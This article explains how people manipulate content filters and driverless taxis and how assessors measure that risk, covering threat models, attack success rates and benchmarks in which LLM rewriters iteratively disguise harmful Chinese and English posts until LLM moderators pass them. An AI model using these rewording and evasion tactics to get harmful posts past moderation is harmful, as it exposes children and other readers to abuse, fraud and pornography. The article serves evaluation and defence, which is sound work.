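# Adversarial manipulation of content filters and autonomous machines: harms outside computer security and how to assess them

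## What adversarial manipulation of a learned system is

In adversarial manipulation, someone chooses or alters what a learned system receives so that it makes a wrong decision, without unauthorised access to the system. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) uses real chat histories to catalogue how users of Roblox, an online games platform popular with children, change their writing to get messages past the chat filter. In Denver, a man stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones around them, as Tangermann reported in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026).

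A learned system is software whose developers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A content filter, such as the Roblox chat filter, decides whether to block a text, image or video, limit its reach, or send it to a human reviewer. A driverless taxi contains several learned systems.

Nobody broke the software in either case. The filter scored the characters it received as it was trained to. The taxi detected cones and kept out of the space they marked, as Waymo, the company that runs the taxis, wants it to do at real roadworks. The adversary, the person doing the manipulating, controlled only the input.

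The filter misreads the message as harmless, whereas the taxi correctly detects real cones, but its programming wrongly assumes that whoever put them there had a reason to close the road. A more accurate detector would help with the first problem but not the second, so an assessor who tests only for misreading will overlook part of the risk.

An adversary can also tamper with a system's training examples. Practitioners call this data poisoning, and it is a separate problem with its own tests and defences.

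### How a filter turns a score into a decision

In most content filters, a model scores each item, often between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles the material the filter should catch. The filter flags items that score at or above a threshold and passes the rest. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) ran two commercial text filters, Azure Content Safety and Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.5, a common baseline when the task has no prescribed threshold.

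Commercial image filters differ in how much of this step they leave to the customer. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. OpenAI's omni-moderation returns a yes-or-no flag along with its scores. Amazon Rekognition returns labels such as "Graphic Violence", each with a confidence score, and Google Cloud SafeSearch rates five categories on a scale from very unlikely to very likely. The researchers therefore had to write their own rule for Amazon and Google, and they treated an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any label or Google rated any relevant category "likely" or higher. A platform that buys one of these services makes the same kind of choice, and its rule affects which errors the filter makes.

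Those errors come in two kinds. A false negative is a harmful item that the filter misses, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags. Take an invented filter and give it 1,000 harmful posts and 1,000 harmless ones:

| Threshold | Harmful posts missed (false negatives) | Harmless posts flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 180 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 210 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 55 more harmful posts but wrongly flags 160 more harmless ones. The model is no better at telling the two groups apart. Their scores still overlap, and the operator has only moved the threshold within that overlap. On a real platform, nearly all posts are harmless, so the right-hand column applies to far more posts than the left.

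A stricter threshold mostly doesn't stop manipulation, because the adversary can change the score. Suppose a threatening message scores 0.8 and a reworded version, which any reader still understands as a threat, scores 0.2. To catch the second version, the operator has to lower the threshold to 0.2, which would also flag many ordinary messages. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* tested this with toxic text altered to exploit differences between what people see and what a model processes. Even the best-tuned thresholds gave limited protection, and aggressive tuning reduced accuracy on a balanced set of benign and toxic sentences so much that it was impractical for a working service.

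### How an automated vehicle gets from sensing to movement

A vehicle has to do more than sort items into two piles. It works in a loop of three stages, which it repeats many times a second:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and other sensors take in the surroundings, and learned models turn the signals into a list of things with positions, such as a cyclist, a cone or a stop sign.
2. **Planning.** The software estimates what those things will do next, sets them against a map and the traffic rules, and picks a path and a speed.
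3. **Movement.** The steering, motor and brakes carry out the plan.

CBS News says a driverless Waymo relies on sensors, radar, cameras, AI software and high-definition maps, which covers the first two stages. The car also needs a threshold, the level of confidence at which it treats a shape at the roadside as a pedestrian and must brake. The car may hit someone if the threshold is too high, while a threshold that is too low makes it stop when no one is there.

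An ordinary stop in Denver, with no adversary involved, shows roughly how the stages fit together. According to CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*, an empty Waymo stopped in a travel lane where there was no stop sign, traffic signal or marked crosswalk. The van behind it stopped too, but the next car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo, leaving the drivers with minor injuries. Waymo says its car detected a pedestrian waiting on the kerb, slowed steadily and stopped to yield, and that the pedestrian then crossed. The van's driver says he saw nobody crossing when the Waymo stopped.

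Both accounts could be true, since a person waiting on a kerb is not yet crossing. But the van's driver could see only the last of the three stages. From outside the car, a stop for a real pedestrian looks the same as a stop for a phantom one, or for someone who stepped up to the kerb to make the car brake. To tell these apart, an assessor needs the vehicle's own records or a test in which the assessor controls what is on the street.

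An adversary can attack the loop in several ways. They can jam or deceive the sensor hardware, which researchers usually treat as a separate field. They can change how an object looks, so that the sensor works properly but the model misinterprets its signal. They can also leave sensing alone and exploit the planner, as in the cone example.

### Evasion and false triggering

An attacker can deliberately cause either kind of error. Evasion causes a false negative by getting something past a system that should have caught it. False triggering causes a false positive by making a system act against something harmless.

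An assessor can infer less from a system's past performance when someone is deliberately causing its errors. An operator can measure ordinary errors on ordinary traffic and expect roughly the same pattern next month. Deliberately caused errors are concentrated wherever an adversary has found a weakness, and they continue for as long as exploiting it works. A filter that misses 5% of harmful images in normal use may miss a far larger share of those that people have prepared to evade it.

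For a content filter, evasion lets a forbidden post reach readers, while false triggering gets an innocent user's post removed or their account penalized. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) distinguish the corresponding attacks on traffic sign recognition. Hiding attacks stop a vehicle from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks make it detect a sign the adversary has chosen where none belongs. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, and one that detects a false sign may brake hard in moving traffic.

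Hiding a sign is harder than planting a false one. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly have a memory between detection and reaction, which keeps a registered sign's type and position until the car has passed it. An adversary who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the detector at every moment when it could register the sign, while one who wants to plant a false sign has to succeed only once. An assessor who tests the detector on separate photographs will miss this, and will probably rate the hiding attack as more dangerous than it is.

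Defences against evasion can also make false triggering easier. If a platform lowers its flagging threshold to catch reworded abuse, an attacker can more easily get a harmless post flagged. Similarly, a car that brakes at fainter signs of a person is safer for pedestrians but easier for someone to stop deliberately.

### The attack success rate

The usual measure of manipulation is the attack success rate, the share of items the system first judged correctly that it judges wrongly after manipulation:

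attack success rate = (items judged correctly at first and wrongly after manipulation) ÷ (items judged correctly at first)

Say a tester gives a filter 1,000 harmful images and it catches 950. The tester alters those 950 and submits them again, and 380 now pass. The attack success rate is 380 ÷ 950, or 40%.

The calculation leaves out the 50 images that the filter missed at the start. They passed without any alteration, so counting them would overstate the alteration's effect. How much this matters depends on the filter. Alecci and colleagues report that, of 1,000 unaltered pornographic images, Google's service missed 15, Amazon's missed 38 and OpenAI's missed 88. Removing the colour from the 912 images that OpenAI's filter had caught let 38 of them through, an attack success rate of 4.17%. Adding the 88 initial misses and dividing by 1,000 would have given 12.6%, three times as high, though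 most of those misses had nothing to do with removing the colour.

The images a filter misses without manipulation still matter to the people who see them. In the worked example, if those 50 still pass, 430 of the 1,000 harmful images get through after the adversary's manipulation. An assessor needs to know both the share missed without manipulation (5%) and the share of the rest lost to it (40%), because a filter can do well on one and badly on the other. A filter that catches very little to begin with may be useless even if it has a low attack success rate on the few items it does catch.

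The meaning of a published success rate also depends on who decides that the first judgement was correct. Alecci and colleagues did not rely on the labels that came with their image collections, because some are doubtful and may not match each company's policy. Instead, they took each service's own verdict on the unaltered image as the starting point and counted changes from "unsafe" to "safe". This measures stability well, but if a service wrongly flags a harmless image and then passes the altered version, the change counts as a successful attack although nobody would come to harm. Such cases make little difference to the rate for a collection of pornography, but they could affect it considerably for a mixed collection.

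The other detail is whether the harm survives the alteration, since a picture can be made to pass a filter by ruining it. When the same researchers added increasing amounts of random noise without limiting the damage, every image that OpenAI's filter had flagged passed at some noise level. That result is little evidence of risk without knowing what a viewer could still make out. For their main comparison, they therefore accepted only altered images that stayed above a set level of similarity to the original. Text needs a similar condition, and *EvoHarmBench* (2026), a test of moderation systems with reworded posts, weighs evasion against whether the harmful intent is still recognisable.

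For false triggering, the tester reverses the formula, starting with harmless items that passed and counting how many the system flags after manipulation.

### A short history

Adversarial manipulation of learned systems began with spam in the early 2000s, when senders of junk email misspelled telltale words and added innocent ones to their messages, and the makers of spam filters retrained their software in response. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network, the type of learned system behind most image recognition, misidentify it. Much of the research that followed assumed an adversary with the skill to calculate such changes, and often with a copy of the model. That assumption is now out of date. The image edits that Alecci and colleagues tried in 2026 are standard ones that require no knowledge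 of the filter.

### Where computer security ends

Computer security deals mainly with unauthorized access, for example through a stolen password or an altered program. Adversarial manipulation requires neither, because it uses inputs the system already accepts. The Roblox user types into the chat box like everyone else, and someone uploading a doctored image uses the ordinary upload button. Wang and colleagues assumed an adversary who knows nothing about the car's model, prepares a sticker using publicly available models and puts it on a sign. Whether the law would call any of this hacking is a separate question.

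An operator's usual security measures do little against this kind of manipulation. Resetting passwords does not help, and in the access log the attack looks like an ordinary customer sending an ordinary file. There may also be no faulty code to repair, because the weakness lies in what the model learned or in what its designers assumed about the people around it.

Manipulation also harms different people than a break-in does. After a break-in, the first worry is usually the operator's own data and services. A successful manipulation leaves these intact and instead harms readers who see the post that got through, children in a chat that was supposed to be safe for them, users whom a platform punishes for something they did not do, or passengers. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes three people in San Francisco who sat in a stationary Waymo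 for six minutes that January while a man punched at its windows. The car would not move with a person so close, so the man could stop it just by standing there. He needed no knowledge of its software and may not have meant to exploit it. The passengers called Waymo's support line, which told them to stay inside, and the car drove off only once he had stepped far enough away. One of the three has since stopped taking Waymos at night.

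## Deciding who would manipulate the system, and what harm would follow

Before testing anything, an assessor writes a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they want, what they can change and what they can learn from the system's responses. An attack success rate means little without a threat model. The same filter might miss 40% of the images it would normally catch when an attacker can submit thousands of altered images and read the score each time, but 3% when the attacker gets one try. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, therefore warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

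An assessor does better to begin with the harm, though researchers usually describe the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues did in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, picks a possible impact and works backwards to the ways an adversary could cause it. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues say in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that this is more likely to produce findings tied to real risks than starting from attack techniques.

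### Six questions, in order

1. What loss is the operator trying to avoid? The answer should name people, as in "a man publishes intimate pictures of his former partner", rather than "the filter misclassifies an image". Many misclassifications hurt nobody, and the Denver cones caused trouble without any misclassification.
2. Who would gain from it? Money, revenge, amusement and a quieter street all count. Some people cause the same failure by accident, so Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm.
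3. What can they change, and what must they leave intact? A spammer can compose any image that still carries the advertisement. A harasser has to keep the victim recognisable.
4. How many attempts do they get? An alteration that works only 4% of the time has a 56% chance of working at least once in 20 independent tries (1 − 0.96²⁰).
5. What feedback do they see? An adversary who can read a score knows whether each change helped. One who sees only that a post disappeared some hours later has to guess.
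6. Is there a cheaper route to the same end? If there is, most adversaries will take it, and the assessor should test that route first.

### Attackers without a plausible motive

Much of the early research on defences would have failed the sixth question. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers assumed much the same adversary. This adversary receives a randomly chosen input *x* that the system normally handles correctly, and may replace it only with a version *x′* whose measured difference from *x*, D(*x*, *x′*), is no more than a small limit ε. Many of the papers justified the limit by saying that a person would not notice the change.

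Gilmer and colleagues asked who would need to work under that limit. They looked for a real product whose attacker had to make an unnoticeable change, and could not find a convincing one. The realistic attackers they did find had more freedom:

| What the adversary has to preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| A particular picture or video, still recognisable | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid |
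| A type of content, in any form | Getting any objectionable picture onto a social media service |
| An ordinary appearance | Passing a face-recognition camera and a guard in disguise |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| The exact look of the original | No convincing example |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture has an odd border. They are on the pirate's side.

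The papers' most common example was a stop sign altered so slightly that only a driverless car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wanted cars to miss the sign could knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may sometimes suit the adversary better, because it may be easier to deny and may go on longer before anyone detects it.

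They also tested whether protection against tiny changes carries over to obvious ones. They took the strongest defence then available for a standard collection of handwritten digits, which had survived many attacks within the usual limit, and altered only the background, leaving the digit readable. The defence failed every time. A cruder attack, which required no knowledge of the model, took a median of six tries to produce an error. Classifying handwritten digits is very different from commercial filtering, but the result is a good reason to ask which changes a vendor's claim of "adversarial robustness" covers before accepting it.

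Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about part of the paper. They argued that a defence that increases ordinary errors should count as making the system less secure, since an adversary can use inputs that the system already gets wrong. Goodfellow thought the number of errors mattered less than how easily an adversary could find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. His view seems right for a determined adversary, but his co-authors' view seems right for a casual one.

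### What attackers do in practice

A skilled attacker with a copy of a model can compute its gradient, which shows how small changes to an input would change its score. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against sophisticated attacks.

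Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident involving gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. When the researchers examined these by hand, the vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found evasion techniques known for decades.

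This sample contains pages near the detector's threshold, which the company had set aside for experts to check, so it would have missed any page that someone had optimised well enough to get a confident "harmless" score. When the researchers ask in their slides whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

An assessor estimating the effort behind an attack can learn from a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure an attack's effort by the number of queries, but an adversary may care more about finishing quickly. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences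 between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Apruzzese and colleagues stress that attackers face a whole service rather than a single model. Facebook's spam filter had four layers, the first of which blocked bulk attempts, and it did not respond instantly. An assessor who answers the questions about attempts and feedback for the model alone will therefore overestimate the adversary. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

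Later work mostly supports this. After testing more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent finding.

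### The case for testing the worst case

Carlini and colleagues concede that the usual limit on how much an attacker may change an input does not match real threats well. They still defend it as a test because a model that breaks under tiny changes will almost certainly break under larger, more realistic ones, although passing proves much less. They also want evaluators to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone works it out.

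Their other argument is that a tester who searches deliberately may find rare failures that random testing would probably miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. Finding such failures matters more for a vehicle than for a spam filter, even if nobody ever attacks the vehicle. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) likewise treats testing with full access to the model as the most accurate measure of a defence, because it allows the strongest attacks.

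Sophisticated attacks can also become cheap. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker who cannot compute gradients might run a similar search by trial and error. A practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues said that the money goes into building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious watermark, rather than into optimising an attack. Other people may then be able to use the tool without understanding it.

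Protection against the worst case has a price, however. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), estimate that training a hardened model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and such models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Leaving aside the training bill, and supposing that every error costs the same, they derive a break-even point:

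*z* = *A* × *p*

Here *A* is the normal model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy lost by hardening. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If an error caused by an adversary is 20 times as harmful as an ordinary one, accuracy can fall to about 79% before hardening stops being worthwhile.

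Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies have no immediate need for hardened models. Manipulation may still be common, because the real cases they collected exclude those that relied on human effort alone, which removes most of what users do to chat filters. They also consider evasion realistic for adversaries with little or partial knowledge of the model. They worry about full-knowledge attacks mainly after a data theft, or where customers have a copy of the software and can take it apart.

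An assessor can account for both sides of this argument by testing the easiest manipulations first and using the results to estimate what will probably happen. A worst-case test is worth adding where a single failure could kill someone or where adversaries can obtain the model. The assessor should report its result as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

### People with good reasons to get past a filter

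Some people who manipulate filters are doing nothing wrong. Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 on Tanaya Narendra, an embryologist who teaches sexual health on Instagram. Two years earlier Meta, which owns Instagram, had told her that it would stop recommending her account to people who did not follow it. She did not want to spend time on appeals, so she respells the word for sex in her subtitles and uses childish names for body parts, although as a doctor she encourages people to use the correct names. Other creators respell or replace the words for rape, pornography and suicide.

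Two of Arpit Sharma's political videos were taken down from Instagram in 2026 after he criticised a politician. He now edits every script with a possible takedown in mind and keeps his hashtags generic. He is anxious because an Indian law lets the government order platforms to block content, so a more accurate filter would not reassure him. The comedian Danish Sait filmed an episode in a gun shop but never uploaded it, so an operator won't find his case in any log.

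If Narendra's videos are the medical information she says they are, the filter should not have caught them, and her respelling corrects a false positive rather than evading the filter in the strict sense. A test based on the filter's classifications would still count it as a successful attack.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) notes that security researchers call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. But a face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other. The paper describes an escalation in which protesters cover their faces, the state improves its software to recognise covered faces, the protesters find another disguise, and the state finally identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Each step looks like ordinary security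 work, but the protesters end up under closer surveillance than before.

They present this as a hypothetical scenario, and it fits a police camera far better than a filter that keeps pornography away from children. Their recommendations follow the same distinction. They recommend that vendors refuse to help clients harden systems against people whose rights are at risk, and that engineers ask how a customer will use the product they are securing. They admit that such voluntary measures have done little to restrain the spyware industry.

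An assessor should therefore list legitimate speakers separately in the threat model and count silencing them as a harm. The test material should include both harmless and harmful respelled posts, and every harmless post that a stricter filter catches should count against that filter. If many health educators are respelling words, the filter is probably blocking too many harmless posts, and fixing that first would give the educators less reason to respell. In some cases, the assessor should advise the operator to leave a gap in the filter open.

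### An invented image-sharing service

The first of two invented examples is a public service that receives 1,000,000 image uploads a day. A learned filter scores every upload, and the service also compares each one with a list of known forbidden images. Human reviewers see whatever the filter flags, and users can appeal. Uploaders learn whether an image was published but never see its score. The service suspends accounts after repeated violations, though opening a new one takes only minutes.

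| Adversary or speaker | Loss | Gain | What they can change | Attempts and feedback | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner | Intimate pictures of someone spread without consent | Revenge or control | Anything, if the victim stays recognisable | A few tries; sees whether the picture goes up | Another service, or private messages |
| Seller of pornography | Children and others see it unasked | Money | Any image that still advertises the product | Thousands of tries across many accounts; can compare results | A service with weaker checks |
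| Harasser | An innocent user loses pictures or an account | Spite or rivalry | Material that the target might share; complaints about the target | Many tries; sees the target's posts vanish | Complaints alone, with no altered image |
| Health educator | Readers miss medical information | An audience | Cropping, covering or relabelling a picture | Many tries; sees removals and falling views | An appeal, if reviewers answer quickly |

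Nobody in the table needs to make changes that people can't notice. The former partner and the seller both want to evade a filter, but they call for different tests. A tester playing the former partner should get a few tries, yes-or-no feedback and only those edits that leave a person recognisable. A tester playing the seller needs many accounts and should test adaptively, changing approach after each response. A low success rate for the former partner would not show that the risk is small, because one picture that gets through can do lasting damage to one person.

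The service keeps its model on its own servers, so this threat model leaves out adversaries who have a copy. That decision needs revisiting if the service builds its filter on a public model, because adversaries could then practise on a similar model.

### An invented fleet of driverless taxis

A company runs 100 driverless taxis in one city, all with the same software. Staff in a control room can talk to passengers and advise a car that is stuck, but they don't steer it. Each car carries a detailed map that includes traffic signs.

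| Adversary or bystander | Loss | Gain | What they can change | Attempts and feedback | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster or objecting resident | Stranded passengers, a blocked street, a delayed ambulance | Amusement, protest or quiet | Their own position and objects in the road | Every passing taxi; sees it stop | Hardly any, since this costs almost nothing |
| Robber or harasser | A threatened passenger who cannot drive away | Money or intimidation | Where they stand | One try per taxi, with many taxis to choose from; sees it stop | Robbing someone on foot |
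| Person who wants a crash | Injury or death | Hostility to the company, or a false injury claim | Signs, markings and objects | Every passing taxi; sees its movement but not what it detected | Damaging the sign or obstructing the road |
| Road worker or pedestrian | Injury, if the taxi ignores them | Safety | Cones, barriers and their own position | Not trying to fool anything | None needed |

Someone trying to crash a self-driving car has the weakest motive of the attackers listed. Carlini and colleagues use misread road signs as an example, but note that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. This attacker stays on the list because a crash could kill someone, but testing should start with a missing or damaged sign. If the map already makes the car stop there, a subtle alteration to the sign may achieve nothing.

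Stopping a taxi is a far more likely aim, and it takes no skill. The table includes the road worker and the pedestrian because they rely on the caution that the prankster exploits. Because the taxis share software, someone who discovers how to stop one has probably discovered how to stop all 100, so the company cannot treat stoppages as independent accidents that are unlikely to happen on the same evening.

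## Testing text filters against people who reword

A user whose comment disappears can change a few words and post it again. Many tests of text filters don't account for this, because the tester runs a fixed set of labelled posts through the filter once and counts the errors. In adaptive testing, a simulated adversary sees each rejection and tries something else.

A fixed set of test posts overstates how well a filter works when users can see that their posts have been removed. Every blocked post counts as a success, although the real author might get the same message through on the third attempt. The wordings are also old, because somebody had to collect them before the test, and once the set is public a vendor can train on it. The filter's score then improves, but people who invent new wordings may evade it as often as before.

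Fixed sets are still worth running because they take few resources and every filter gets the same posts, so a difference in score reflects the filters. In an adaptive test, the score also depends partly on how good the simulated adversary is.

*Read Over the Lines* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2024) lists five classes of rewording from an earlier review: lookalike characters, soundalike spellings, added negations, inserted words that disturb the model's score, and misspellings. An assessor should add metaphor and the private slang of a community to this list. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl and colleagues, 2018) discussed how to evade hate-speech detectors, but the detectors of that time predate the large language models that many platforms now use as moderators.

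### One attempt per post

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fixed test on 12 language models. They gave each model two versions of each post, identical except that Chinese characters in one were replaced with similar-looking forms. Across 176,916 comparisons, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points with the altered text, and the share of other posts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points.

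Those net figures understate how many decisions changed. Choosing among four labels, the models lost only 5.0 points of accuracy, but they kept just 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the originals. The net loss was smaller because the alteration also turned some wrong answers into right ones. An assessor who wants an attack success rate needs to compare each decision before and after the alteration.

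The rules for altering the characters were set in advance, and nobody changed them after seeing what the models caught, so the rise of 6.1 points may be less tolerable than it sounds.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting

*EvoHarmBench* tests filters against an adversary that learns. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba collected 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts fall into five categories of about 1,000 each: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that tries to draw users to another contact channel. Professional moderators recorded each post's meaning and how its author had disguised it.

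The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar meanings and disguises, with at most 25 posts in each. For every cluster, a program repeats four steps up to twelve times:

1. A rewriting model applies one shared strategy to all the posts in the cluster.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A comparison model reads the original and the rewrite, and scores from 1 to 5 how well a person could still recognise the harmful meaning.
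4. Another model studies the verdicts, reasons and scores, and proposes a new strategy. The program adopts it only if it does better on the same posts.

A rewrite succeeds only if it passes the moderator and also scores at least 3 for meaning.

The main test covered seven leading language models, each with written instructions to act as a moderator:

| Model | Posts missed without new rewriting | Successful rewrites after twelve rounds |
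|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Three small open models, each tested in its original form and in a version retrained for moderation, averaged 91.2%.

The middle column comes from an appendix in which the researchers submitted the same posts as users had written them, with the same instructions. Lenient instructions therefore cannot explain the 42-point rise. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from rejections, because even the first automated rewrite makes a difference. The researchers report that success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a limit that starts after a dozen rounds would come too late.

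These percentages are shares of all the posts, including those that a model missed from the start, so they are not attack success rates as defined earlier. On average, the models caught 61.6% of the posts before any new rewriting. Even if they missed all the other posts again after the rewriting, it must have gotten at least another 41.9% of all posts past them, which is 68% of those first caught.

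Results also varied by category. Averaged over the seven large models, rewriting succeeded for 91.7% of pornographic posts and 89.8% of gambling and fraud posts, but for 62.5% of abusive ones. GPT-5.5 let through 73.1% overall, but 97.7% in the gambling and fraud category and 46.8% in the abuse category. In 139 of the 229 clusters, average success was above 80%. All the posts in a cluster share one strategy, so a person who found one that often succeeds could reuse it or pass it on.

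### How much of this would happen on a platform

The simulated adversary in *EvoHarmBench* has advantages that few users have. Over twelve rounds on a full cluster, it makes at least 300 submissions and receives the moderator's explanation for every verdict. Someone whose comment is removed usually gets no explanation, and an account that sends hundreds of rejected posts is likely to attract attention. The test has no account limits, human reviewers or user reports.

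Success also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. When the researchers kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator but switched to a weaker open model for the rewriting, success fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, barely above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed with no new rewriting. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the figure was 12.3%, mainly because it refused, wrote something harmless or returned a warning. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the tester chose a rewriter that did the task poorly or refused it.

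A limit on attempts gives less protection than these points suggest, because people can practise on other filters. The researchers took 1,000 final rewrites aimed at each of three leading models and submitted them to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% got past the new model on the first attempt, although the rewriting program had never received a verdict from it. The same models missed between 31.7% and 37.1% of the posts when the program had not rewritten them.

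The readability condition also needs checking because the language model that applied it could see the original post, while a reader on the platform sees only the rewrite. The researchers had people check 438 rewrites that had passed the moderators. People found the harmful meaning in 228 (84%) of the 272 rewrites that the comparison model had accepted as readable, and in 128 of the 166 that it had rejected. These proportions are approximate, since the published counts do not quite fit the sampling plan, which allowed for at most 260 accepted rewrites.

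This check does not show that the success rates are a conservative lower bound, as the researchers conclude. If 16% of the counted successes had lost their harmful meaning, the average success rate falls from 80.3% to about 67%. Counting readable rewrites that the comparison model wrongly rejected would raise it again, but about 86% of all the remaining rewrites would have to have passed the moderators to bring it back to 80.3%. The real figure is probably between two-thirds and four-fifths, which is still high.

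The rates may also not carry over to English, because all the posts are in Chinese, whose writing system offers many ways to disguise a word. Every post had already got past a platform's moderation, so the 38.4% that the models missed at the start is weak evidence of how often they would miss harmful posts in general. The moderators had instructions to pass unclear cases, which probably raised the miss rates both before and after rewriting.

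Alibaba has an interest in the subject, because the team behind the benchmark also builds moderation models. The ranking shows no obvious favouritism, since Alibaba's own Qwen did worse than three American competitors. But the team is not releasing the raw posts, so outsiders cannot fully repeat the work.

### Over-blocking in TaeBench

*EvoHarmBench* contains no harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would get a perfect score. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) built a fixed English-language set and extended it to test both for harmful text that a filter misses and for harmless text that it blocks.

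The Amazon researchers ran 25 attack methods against three toxicity classifiers they had trained. This produced 936,742 altered comments, about half of them duplicates. Automated checks removed the duplicates, along with ungrammatical or unnatural comments and those that were no longer toxic, leaving 264,672. In samples of 200, people judged 94% of the remaining comments toxic, compared with 89% of the raw ones.

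Zhu and colleagues then tried part of the set on four other filters: Detoxify, an open classifier; OpenAI's moderation service; Llama Guard, Meta's open safety model; and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia that here ran on GPT-3.5. These are the results for comments taken from Wikipedia discussion pages:

| Filter | Toxic comments missed, original | Toxic comments missed, altered | Altered harmless comments flagged |
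|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 24.1% | 21.7% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Not reported | 8.9% | 60.3% |

The highest success rate, 77%, was against Llama Guard, which had already missed 44% of the unaltered comments. OpenAI's service did no worse on altered Wikipedia comments than on the originals, but its miss rate on tweets rose from 24.9% to 36.4%.

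NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rate but flagged three in five of the altered harmless comments, while Llama Guard had the fewest false alarms, so the two measures favor different filters. The last column overstates everyday over-blocking, because the researchers had altered those 1,575 comments to cause false alarms in their own classifiers. It still shows how much a filter can lower its miss rate by flagging too readily.

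The tested versions are now old. A more recent paper, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), repeated an earlier study of hate-speech detectors and found that OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly more robust than its predecessor against hate campaigns designed to evade detection.

The requirement that text look natural is a less obvious limitation. Zhu and colleagues asked people rating naturalness to consider whether the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to hide the meaning. Many chat users do this, so the set leans towards evasion that looks like ordinary writing and probably underrepresents open respelling. For most platforms, a better requirement is that readers understand the post, however odd it looks.

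### Reliance on slurs in Twitch's AutoMod

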